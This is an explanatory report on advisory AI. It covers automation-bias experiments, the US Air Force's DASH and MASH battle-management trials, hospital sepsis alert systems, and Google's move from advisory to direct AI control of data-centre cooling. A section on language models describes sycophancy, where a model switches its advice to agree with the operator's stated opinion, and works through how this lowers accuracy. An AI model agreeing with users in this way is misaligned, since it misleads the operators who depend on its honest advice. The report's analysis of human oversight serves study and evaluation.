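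Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. None of the seven studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much of the participants' reluctance to change their decisions came from deciding first.

A small experiment suggests that people are less likely to follow an AI's mistakes when its advice comes after a delay. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people looked for targets in a simulated drone flight while an AI marked each object red for a target or blue for a non-target. One AI marked objects instantly and the other after a delay. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time with the instant marks and 61.1% with the delayed ones. The delayed AI was also more accurate overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. But greater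 accuracy should, if anything, have led people to trust that AI more and follow its mistakes more often.

The instant marks also led different people into the same mistakes. When Baker and colleagues combined individual answers into simulated teams of eight, the teams were 74% accurate when the instant marks were wrong and 100% accurate when delayed marks were wrong. A second opinion is worth less if the same AI has already swayed both people. People in real teams talk to each other, so their results could differ.

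A battle manager under attack may not have time to form an opinion before seeing the AI's advice, but a nurse with several minutes could write one down first, at least in the cases where a missed error would be most serious.

### Practice with known failures

Most experiments test beginners. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study in the 2024 review gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback on the correct answers. With feedback, people and AI together scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 below without it, but neither figure clearly differs from zero. The average result may therefore be too pessimistic about experienced operators. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, which would have been the best test of its effect.

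There is less evidence on whether teaching people an AI's specific weaknesses helps. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and others in which explaining the weaknesses improved performance on a control task.

A general warning to be careful can lower a team's accuracy. In the radar example, suppose the operator who accepts 95% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice is given such a warning and becomes more suspicious of all advice. The rates fall to 70% and 30%. The operator now catches far more of the AI's mistakes but also rejects more of its right advice, and the team's accuracy drops from 90.1% to 88.1%. Training needs to show operators which cases the AI gets wrong, such as aircraft at the edge of radar range, so that they reject more of its advice in those cases and keep accepting the rest.

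Practice with an AI's failures becomes more important as the AI improves, because operators see fewer of them on the job. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Planting errors in live work can show whether the effects of practice have lasted.

### When the adviser is a language model

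A language model that says "this is definitely hostile" may influence an operator more than the evidence justifies. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the advice was right affected their confidence less. These ratings don't measure how much wrong advice people accepted.

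An AI's wording can help operators if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right. Li and Steyvers cite earlier work in which people were better at picking out correct answers when a model conveyed its confidence well in words. They also found that language models differed widely in how well their numerical scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Engineers should therefore check the wording of the model they use by counting how often answers with "definitely" and answers with "probably" are right.

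Language models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. The experiments with dots and aircraft can't show how much harm this does, because the advice didn't depend on what the person had answered. The radar example illustrates the possible effect on accuracy. In 180 of the 1,000 cases the AI is right and the operator would be wrong, and in 50 the AI is wrong and the operator would be right. If the operator states an opinion first and the model switches to the operator's answer in half of these disagreements, it loses 90 right answers and gains 25, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 83.5%. If it always switches, its accuracy falls to 77%, the same as the operator's. The operator may also feel more certain because the AI seems to agree.

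Operators can still decide first, as long as they record their answer where the model can't read it. Before deployment, engineers can also ask the model each question twice, with opposite opinions attached, and count how often its advice changes.

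## What have the US Air Force's trials of advisory AI shown?

Experiments with coloured dots and pictures of aircraft are useful for measuring how people treat advice, but the US Air Force has tried advisory AI on tasks much closer to a battle manager's work. In April 2025 it began bringing battle managers and software engineers together in Las Vegas for two-week trials, each called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It held three in 2025. In May 2026 it combined the three kinds of tool from those trials in a larger trial called MASH (the M stands for "multi"), and in July 2026 it held another DASH.

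All the tools in these trials give advice. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force wants an AI staff officer that drafts plans, not an AI commander that orders the use of lethal force. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that leads the trials, talks about people being "on the loop". In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he explains that the computer would then do all the sorting and recommending while a person still made the final decisions, which most writers would call having a person "in the loop".

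### How a sprint works

Each of the 2025 trials concentrated on one decision. The trials drew on a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. In DASH 1, crews had to work out what they could and should do about something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. In DASH 2, they chose the best available weapon for a target. DASH 3 covered courses of action, which add the tankers, jamming and reconnaissance that an attack needs.

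DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the procedure. Battle managers first work through a simulated battle with the tools they use at their home bases, while the engineers watch. The engineers then write a small program for the decision in question and test it repeatedly in further simulations, where the battle managers tell them what is wrong with it. At the end, crews use the finished tools in a battle like the first one. Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory compare the speed, number and quality of the decisions, and record the operators' workload.

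One weakness of this design is that the run without AI comes first. By the final run, the crews have had up to two weeks of practice and might have become faster without any new tool. The official account of DASH 1, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), describes the later scenarios as "similar but not identical". That stops crews from repeating remembered answers, but they still get better at the job. In DASH 2, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, crews without AI competed directly against crews with it. This would be a better comparison if the Air Force assigned people at random, but it hasn't said whether it did.

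The Air Force's main aim is to find out what software to buy. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model of 52 decisions, told DefenseScoop, "We're not professional scientists," although he said they were trying to follow the scientific method. The squadron that hosts the trials turns what it learns into requirements for future contracts. This is a sensible way to write requirements, but it means the figures come from an organisation that already wants the product. The Air Force has also published only summaries of the results, not the full data.

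### What the Air Force reported

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on Ohlund's team, gave reporters several of the DASH 2 figures, which appear in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Others come from Ohlund, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and from the official release, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Henley wrote the official accounts of the next two trials, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) for DASH 3 and *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026) for MASH.

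| Trial | Decision | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What to do about something on the battlefield | Crews with AI decided seven times as fast | Three times as many valid options | Errors about as common as people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use | About 8 seconds against 16 minutes (Claude); 16 times as fast (Ohlund) | 10 against 3 (Claude); 30 times more (official release) | Errors about as common as people's (official release); some options not viable (Claude) |
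| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which course of action to take | Under a minute against about 19 minutes | No figure | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one (one officer) | No figure | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | What to do about a target, and how | No figure | No figure | No figure |

### How much faster?

The figures for DASH 2 differ. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain by comparing the time per option, since the AI produced ten options and the people produced three. Ohlund's figure was 16-fold, and one of the battle managers told DefenseScoop that the process without AI took about ten minutes, not 16.

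The counts of options vary just as much. Ten options is about three times as many as three, far below the official 30 times. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is about 100 times Claude's figure for people. The Air Force has not reconciled these numbers. Some may describe one company's tool and others an average, or some may include slightly altered options counted as new ones.

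On any of these figures, the computer produces options far faster than people do, but an operator has to check an option before using it. In Claude's comparison, the AI saves 952 seconds and gives the battle manager ten options, so checking each for 95 seconds would use up almost all the time saved. Reading 6,000 options at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. The tools therefore rank their options and the crew looks at the top few, so the quality of the ranking matters much more than the length of the list. None of the published figures measures the quality of the ranking separately.

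The most useful speed figure is the seven-fold gain in DASH 1, because it measures how long crews took to decide with the tools. A crew also got faster in MASH, according to Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could now do five or six in that time. This is only one officer's account, and his team had had a week to get used to the work, but practice alone is unlikely to explain all of a five-fold gain.

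Making one decision much faster may do little to speed up the whole operation. If all 13 battle-management decisions took equally long, cutting the time for one by 95% would shorten the process by only 7%. The saving would be larger if that decision were the slowest, as planning a course of action may well be. This is a good reason for the Air Force to try several tools in sequence, as it did in MASH.

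### Is 97% against 48% a fair comparison?

The most striking result came from DASH 3, where the best tool's courses of action were viable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's. Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

The 97% figure comes from one company's tool. Before the trial, everyone received about 20 pages of documents, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers and how likely each was to work. That company's engineers cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewrote the prose so that their program could read it. The people had to read and remember the same pages, and often forgot or misremembered details under pressure. The result therefore owes a good deal to the engineers' careful preparation.

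The comparison also sets the best tool against typical people, which favors the AI even if the tools differ only by luck. If all seven tools in the trial had a 90% chance of producing a viable plan, and the evaluators scored 50 plans from each, the best tool would score about 95% on average. An advantage of about five points can't explain a gap of 49, but a buyer would want to know how the other six tools did. In DASH 2, one company's recommendations were valid only about 70% of the time.

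The people worked in unusually difficult conditions. The organisers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and kept them under stress. Most had experience only in air operations, and one was an airman with two years' training who had never worked with electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified imitations of their real networks and data. The 48% figure therefore doesn't show how often battle managers get their everyday work right. But in a war they would also face unfamiliar problems with too little time, and those may be the situations in which they need help.

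The Air Force judged which plans were viable but has not said whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. Judges who know can be too generous to a new tool or too hard on it. Hiding the source would take almost no effort, although the judges might still guess it from a plan's style.

DASH 3 is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can plan better than a hurried crew on an unfamiliar problem, but weak evidence about familiar work. In the first two trials, the machines made errors about as often as people did. That is a respectable result for software that engineers had written in a week or two, but it gives operators little reason to defer to the software.

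### The clouds that the software didn't know about

Claude gave an example of what went wrong in DASH 2. A tool might match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud cover, which can stop the sensor from detecting the target. The option looks fine on a list, and Breaking Defense points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

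Claude attributed the problem to the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in every check. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the host squadron, said the Air Force had not given the software any weather data in some experiments, so it could not consider the weather, which a battle manager would have done automatically.

The engineers had watched battle managers at work and sat close enough to ask them questions, but they still missed this. The simulation may explain why, since engineers who learn the work from a simulation can miss what it leaves out. According to Henley's account of DASH 3, the simulation could not fully include weather in any of the 2025 trials. If no clouds appeared on the screen, a battle manager had no reason to mention them and an engineer had no reason to ask.

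In DASH 3 the organisers added weather by hand, for example by announcing during the exercise that an airfield had closed or that a flight would be late. Finney told SIGNAL Media that weather was an important part of the trial, while Ohlund says in the official account that it "wasn't a primary focus". Such announcements test whether a crew and its tool can change a plan, but not whether the tool checks for cloud before it recommends an infrared weapon. The trial that produced the 97% may therefore not have tested for the best-known failure of DASH 2.

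Ohlund also reported that his team saw no hallucinations (outputs that are made up or unrelated to the question) in DASH 3. This is encouraging, but a plan without hallucinations can still fail because of the weather.

### What changed when engineers sat beside operators

Many of the engineers' questions were basic, such as what a code word in the chat log meant or what each member of a battle management crew did. Some engineers ran through the simulation themselves while airmen told them what to do. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager in DASH 2, saw the tools improve between the first demonstration and the final simulations as the companies learned "to speak the language" and fit their software into the crew's routine.

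The Air Force learned from the engineers too. Mohan noticed that the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message, and took this as a sign that the service should organise its data better. Engineers had trouble combining data from different sources, and one team asked the Air Force to release sample data when it invites proposals, so that companies could prepare.

Two weeks is short compared with the months that embedded engineers have spent with Army units. For one company in DASH 2, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, but the company seems to have found the fault too late for the final results. Close contact helped the engineers find faults quickly, but another week might have improved the tool more than anything they did in the first two.

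At MASH the engineers sat directly behind the operators. Elizabeth Frost, who led the research laboratory's part in the trial, said that the number and quality of courses of action rose remarkably in the second week, and credited the collaboration. However, the operators had also had a week to learn the tools, which may explain some of the improvement. The Air Force could separate the two effects by randomly assigning some of the engineering teams to another building, where they would receive only written reports from the operators. With seven teams in a trial the estimate would be rough, but it would improve if the Air Force did this in every trial.

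### Did operators trust the tools, and should they have?

Henley reports that many operators came to DASH 3 as sceptics and grew more confident as they used the tools. One of them, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, had doubted that software could handle such a difficult and nuanced task, but found that some of its plans were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good place to start. This seems a healthy kind of trust, because she expected to finish the plan herself. However, the evidence consists of only a few quotations in official articles, and Henley describes the evidence from DASH 1 on operators' confidence as anecdotal.

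More trust is an improvement only if operators keep rejecting bad advice. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, described a situation where that would be hard. When he needs to investigate something, he thinks first of a reconnaissance aircraft, but a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. A tool that suggested the satellite would be useful to him. But he also said he lacks the training to make full use of the other services' equipment, so he might not notice if the satellite was the wrong choice. Operators often benefit most from advice on the subjects they know least about, where they are also least able to check it.

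MASH partly remedied this by adding members of the Space Force to the crews, so somebody in the room could judge a suggestion about satellites. Ohlund also pointed out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, and instead prepares options for the commander who does. That commander's staff might catch a mistake, unless they assume the battle manager has already checked.

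### Joining and swapping rival tools

DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* explains that each simulation in MASH linked three tools from different companies. The first identified what the crew could do about a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and the third added the supporting aircraft and timing. The research laboratory built software called an orchestrator, which passes data between the tools in a form that each can read. Operators saw the same screen whichever company's tools were running.

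The government owns this layer, so it can replace one company's tool and keep the rest. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), the official account of the July 2026 trial, the laboratory's Kevin McFarland says that the Air Force is no longer tied to one supplier's closed system. This approach is a promising answer to the dependence that worries critics of Maven, but the Air Force has so far shown it only in two-week trials. Somebody will also have to maintain the layer for as long as operators rely on it.

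Linking tools also allows a mistake in one to carry over into the next. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. A crew can stop an early mistake from spreading by checking the result of each step, but the checks use up some of the time saved. The common screen spares operators from learning a new layout when the Air Force replaces the tool behind it, but the new tool will fail in different cases, and the screen may not show that the tool has changed.

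In July the laboratory went further by showing engineers and operators live measurements of each run, so they could see immediately whether a tool helped. This should speed up repairs, but it could also tempt engineers to improve what the laboratory measures, such as the time per decision, at the expense of what it doesn't. The squadron made the scenario harder by changing the rules of engagement (the orders on when a crew may use force) during the battle, but the trial was still a simulation on an unclassified network. Ohlund had said after DASH 3 that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

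### A better tool or a better team?

Most of the figures describe the software's output. The eight seconds, the 6,000 options and the 97% would be the same if no battle managers had taken part. An organisation that buys advisory AI needs to know how often a crew using the tool chooses a sound plan.

Suppose that 70% of a tool's options are viable, as with the company in DASH 2. A crew that always takes the first option gets a viable plan 70% of the time. A second crew using the same tool spots two-thirds of the bad options, never rejects a good one, and moves to the next option after each rejection. Of every 100 options it looks at, it accepts 70 good ones and 10 bad ones, so its plan is viable 87.5% of the time. If 97% of the tool's options were viable, the same checking would raise the crew's success rate only from 97% to 99%.

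The Air Force has probably collected much of the data it needs to measure this. Researchers gathered data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, and recorded operators' workload in July 2026. Frost said the July trial showed that a well-designed team can free up an operator's attention, but the official account includes no workload figures. The Air Force also hasn't published how often crews accepted a flawed recommendation in any of the trials. It could find out by including a few infrared weapons in the options for a target under cloud and counting how many crews choose one.

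## What have hospitals and data centres learned from advisory AI?

Hospitals have used advisory AI on real patients for years and can count actual deaths, which is impossible in a simulated battle. Much of their published experience concerns *sepsis*, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news brief from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses.

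Three American systems try to catch sepsis sooner, and all three are advisory.

### Epic's model and alert fatigue

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score between 0 and 100 and alerts the medical team when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays. NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute, summarises the results, published in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%) even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, or about 6,900. Only about one in eight of the flagged stays (843) involved sepsis.

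Epic had reported much better figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis. Billing codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began, and an alert is useful only if it arrives before doctors recognise the sepsis.

Epic's model often failed that test, perhaps because one of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall. The figure fell to 63% with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only the data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of what the model detected was the doctors' own suspicion, so an alert that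 follows an order for antibiotics is weak confirmation that the doctor was right.

*Alert fatigue* sets in when people stop responding to alarms because most of them are false. According to the commentary, staff at one large hospital system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. If Michigan's staff had acknowledged the same share at random, they would have acknowledged alerts for about 110 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Staff who know their patients would probably choose better than chance, but the model would give them little help in choosing.

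The Michigan study measured how often the alerts were right, so it can't show whether they affected patients' survival. It also covers only one hospital system. Researchers often measure a model's accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result in Michigan was 0.63, while *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across several hospitals.

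In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 patient visits at four hospital systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and outperformed the old version at every site.

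Most of its alarms were still false. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, but four in five flags were still false because fewer than 2% of the patients studied there had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied between hospitals, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold, while the reverse would give Emory many more false alarms.

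Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version saves lives.

The researchers would have preferred to test both versions in *silent running*, where a model works on live data but staff cannot see its output. The hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so only the old version ran silently, after the new one had taken over. These hospitals felt unable to do without a model with a poor record, although advisory AI is supposed to be easy to switch off. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

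### TREWS and the problem of quick responders

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) with nurses and intensive-care doctors. It flags possible sepsis in the patient's electronic record, and a clinician reviews the flag and confirms it if sepsis seems likely. At one hospital, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a few fixed criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

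The main study, published in 2022, followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

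Clinicians' response times were not randomly assigned, so differences in patient outcomes may have had other causes. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients whose alerts went unanswered for more than three hours may have had a small or overwhelmed care team, which could have harmed them with or without an alert.

An example with invented numbers, in which the alert saves nobody, shows how much this could matter. Of 1,000 patients on calm wards, 12% die, and staff confirm 80% of the alerts promptly. Of 1,000 patients on overloaded wards, 20% die, and staff confirm 40% promptly. Then 176 of the 1,200 patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly die (14.7%), compared with 144 of the other 800 (18%). The gap is 3.3 points, the same as in the study.

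The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, so the real bias is probably smaller than this. It could even be in the opposite direction, if staff responded fastest to the patients who looked most ill. But all 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones and doesn't show how many more patients would survive if a hospital bought TREWS. Several authors also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS (Medical Xpress, 2022).

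The October 2026 commentary contrasts TREWS with Epic's model and argues that designing TREWS with clinicians was a major reason for its better results. This is plausible, and the commentary acknowledges that the systems also differed in other ways. However, the Michigan researchers counted missed cases and false alarms, while the TREWS researchers compared death rates, so the two studies can't establish how much better TREWS is or why.

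In April 2026 the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared the commercial version of TREWS for sale. CIDRAP explains that this kind of clearance means a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. TREWS remains advisory under the clearance, because its flag "should not be used as the sole basis" for deciding that a patient has sepsis. The clearance covers sepsis that develops within 24 hours, while CIDRAP describes warnings up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects anything.

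### Sepsis Watch and the nurses' phone calls

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina started its own project in 2016. It already had pop-up sepsis alerts, but staff had learned to dismiss them, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Clinicians, administrators and data scientists therefore planned what should happen after an alert while the engineers were still building the model. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* explains that the model, Sepsis Watch, was trained on data from 42,000 hospital stays and estimates every hour each patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours.

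The alert goes to a rapid response nurse, who watches the scores on a tablet. The nurse phones the patient's emergency doctor, the doctor decides whether to treat, and the app tracks the treatment until it is complete. About seven patients a day were at high risk in the pilot, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, so the nurses could reasonably phone a doctor about each one.

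Royer (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, summarises what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and the sociologist Elizabeth Anne Watkins found when they studied how the hospital made this work. Doctors were used to telling nurses what was wrong with a patient, and now nurses were telling doctors. The nurses had not seen the patients they were calling about, and the model's output showed that a patient was at risk but not why. Managers thought the emergency department was the best place to catch sepsis, but the doctors there didn't consider it a priority and complained that the system interfered with their judgement.

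The nurses worked out for themselves how to get doctors to listen. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* reports that they timed their calls to suit the doctors' schedules and sometimes waited so they could discuss several patients in one call. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how they also asked doctors how they were, to judge their mood, and used their own clinical knowledge to make the case for a patient. Elish and Watkins call this *repair work*, because the new system had disrupted the usual ways of working and somebody had to repair them. The work wore the nurses down.

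None of this was in the technical plan. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins argue that people who work on AI value invention and theory, which they describe as "typically elite and masculine forms of work", and overlook the daily effort of making a system function. Another, simpler reason is probably that the plan included the phone call as a single step, and nobody could know how doctors would react until nurses began to ring them. A hospital that budgeted only for the software and tablets would have left out much of the nurses' work.

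Elish had unusually good access because she worked with the developers. She also co-wrote the Duke team's paper about the system, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), so she was not a detached observer. But her involvement makes her less likely to have exaggerated the problems.

Hospital managers told the researchers that Sepsis Watch had "dramatically improved" care. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls had helped by keeping sepsis in the doctors' minds, regardless of what the model contributed. Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* records that Duke's registered study put all 32,003 patients in one group with no comparison, so the study can't show whether they were right. The hospital could find out by using the model to choose which patients nurses call about in some weeks and a simple checklist in others.

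After the pilot, Duke extended the system to the emergency departments of all three of its hospitals (Malone, 2020, *Duke’s Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED*). *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) has since tested the model on 205,005 visits to the emergency departments of another organisation, Summa Health. Such a test can show whether the model predicts sepsis in different patients, but not whether Summa's doctors would take the nurses' calls.

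### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

Few studies have examined what hospitals and data centres learned from advisory AI. The 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of the 11 studies it covered measured what happened to care or patients after a hospital introduced a sepsis alert.

The best evidence comes from two randomised trials described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). An American hospital randomly assigned 598 emergency patients with sepsis to normal care or to an alert that also notified a pharmacist. The alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under normal care, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the prediction. In a Thai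 hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The Thai staff were already quick, so the alert could save less time.

A larger body of weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that patients were 19% less likely to die where hospitals had introduced an alert. But hospitals often improve their training and procedures at the same time, so comparing deaths before and after can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the alert.

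The University of California, San Diego, also sends its sepsis alerts to nurses first. An emergency doctor there may have 15 to 20 patients, and won't see an alert in a record that isn't open. The nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, and the patients in those cases were more likely to receive antibiotics in time. The nurses may have passed on the clearest cases, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway. But if the nurses were good at spotting false alarms, the doctors had less reason to start ignoring the alerts they received.

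A newer AI alert removes that filter by calling the rapid response team automatically. Like the Special Operations warning tool, it both acts and advises. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, Cheng (2026) describes an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues in which fewer patients died and the team was called out more often. This association doesn't prove that the automatic calls saved the patients. The extra calls also leave the team less available to other patients.

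### How Google's cooling system moved from advice to control

Data centres use a lot of electricity to run the pumps, fans and chillers that remove heat from their servers. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended how to set this equipment. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out by hand. According to *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool*, a press report reposted by MacSurfer, the AI cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

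The operators learned to spread the cooling load across more machines instead of fewer by following the AI's advice (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). But they reported that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could save as much energy without making all the changes manually. By 2018 Google had given the AI direct control in several data centres.

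The new system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and picks the best combination within its safety limits. That makes 288 decisions a day. An operator who needed ten minutes to check and carry out each one would have 48 hours of work every day, so an advisory system could not have adjusted the cooling so often. In the earlier calculation, *D*, the cost of review and delay, was high, while the safety limits kept *C*, the cost of a wrong action, low.

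Google described eight safety mechanisms. Before acting, the AI estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards the uncertain ones. It checks its choice against limits the operators have set, and the data centre's own control system checks the instructions again. While the AI is in control, Google's software monitors whether it stays within these limits and keeps the cloud-based AI in constant contact with the equipment. If the AI breaks a limit, the controls automatically switch to a neutral state.

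The remaining mechanisms concern handing back control. Operators can take over at any time, and their commands override the AI's. The data centre then gradually returns to the fixed rules it used before, so that the equipment doesn't change speed suddenly. Without those rules, an operator who switched off the AI would have to run the cooling by hand.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. At launch, direct control reduced the energy used per unit of cooling by 12% compared with past performance. Nine months later the reduction was about 30%, which Gamble and Gao attribute to additional training data. One operator was surprised to see the AI use winter weather to produce colder water than usual.

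The 30% saving reported for direct control is in energy per unit of cooling, while the 40% reported for the earlier system is in total cooling energy, so the difference doesn't show that advice worked better. Google compared the AI with its data centres' past performance, not with similar centres where operators were still following recommendations. The figures also come from the company that built the system. They are good evidence that direct control was practical, but they can't show how much more energy it saved than advice would have.

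### Which of these features does military work share?

Google could move to direct control within two years partly because cooling tolerates mistakes unusually well. The sepsis systems, even those that have run for longer, still leave treatment decisions to clinicians.

| | Sepsis alerts | Data-centre cooling | Battle management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Hours or days, and often unclear, since treatment may prevent what the alert predicted | Minutes or hours, from thermometers and meters | Quick for fuel; slow or absent for judgements about an enemy's intentions |
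| Reversibility | Staff can stop an unnecessary drug, but a missed case may be fatal | Easy within the limits | Easy for a plan, harder once aircraft leave, impossible once a weapon hits |
| Clarity of the goal | Everyone wants patients to live, but experts disagree about when sepsis begins | Use less energy and keep the servers cool | Several goals compete, and commanders may change their order during a battle |
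| Who bears the cost of a false alarm | Nurses and doctors, and patients who receive drugs they don't need | The company, which also keeps the savings | Battle managers and aircrews, and sometimes civilians |

The last row may explain why bad sepsis alerts stayed in use for so long. The managers who choose a system don't answer its alarms, and Scientific American describes nurses who watched an imperfect product become hospital policy and then had to deal with it. The operators' complaint led Google to change its system. Armed forces resemble hospitals in this respect, since the office that buys a system doesn't have to deal with its false warnings.

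Some military work, such as planning fuel deliveries to a base, is more like cooling a data centre. The goal is measurable, feedback is quick, and people can usually correct mistakes the next day. Software could control parts of this work within fixed limits, as Google's does for cooling. Deciding whether an approaching aircraft is hostile is much more like diagnosing sepsis. In both, true cases are rare, most alarms are false, and a missed case can kill people.

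War also differs from both civilian cases because an enemy can find out what triggers a warning and send cheap decoys until tired crews stop responding. The false-alarm rate that engineers measured in peacetime may therefore be much lower than the rate in war.

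## Do operators still decide when advice comes fast?

Critics of advisory AI argue that when recommendations are numerous, quick and usually right, even careful operators end up approving them without reading them. The AI then makes the decisions in practice, while the organisation believes a person does.

### How many seconds for each decision?

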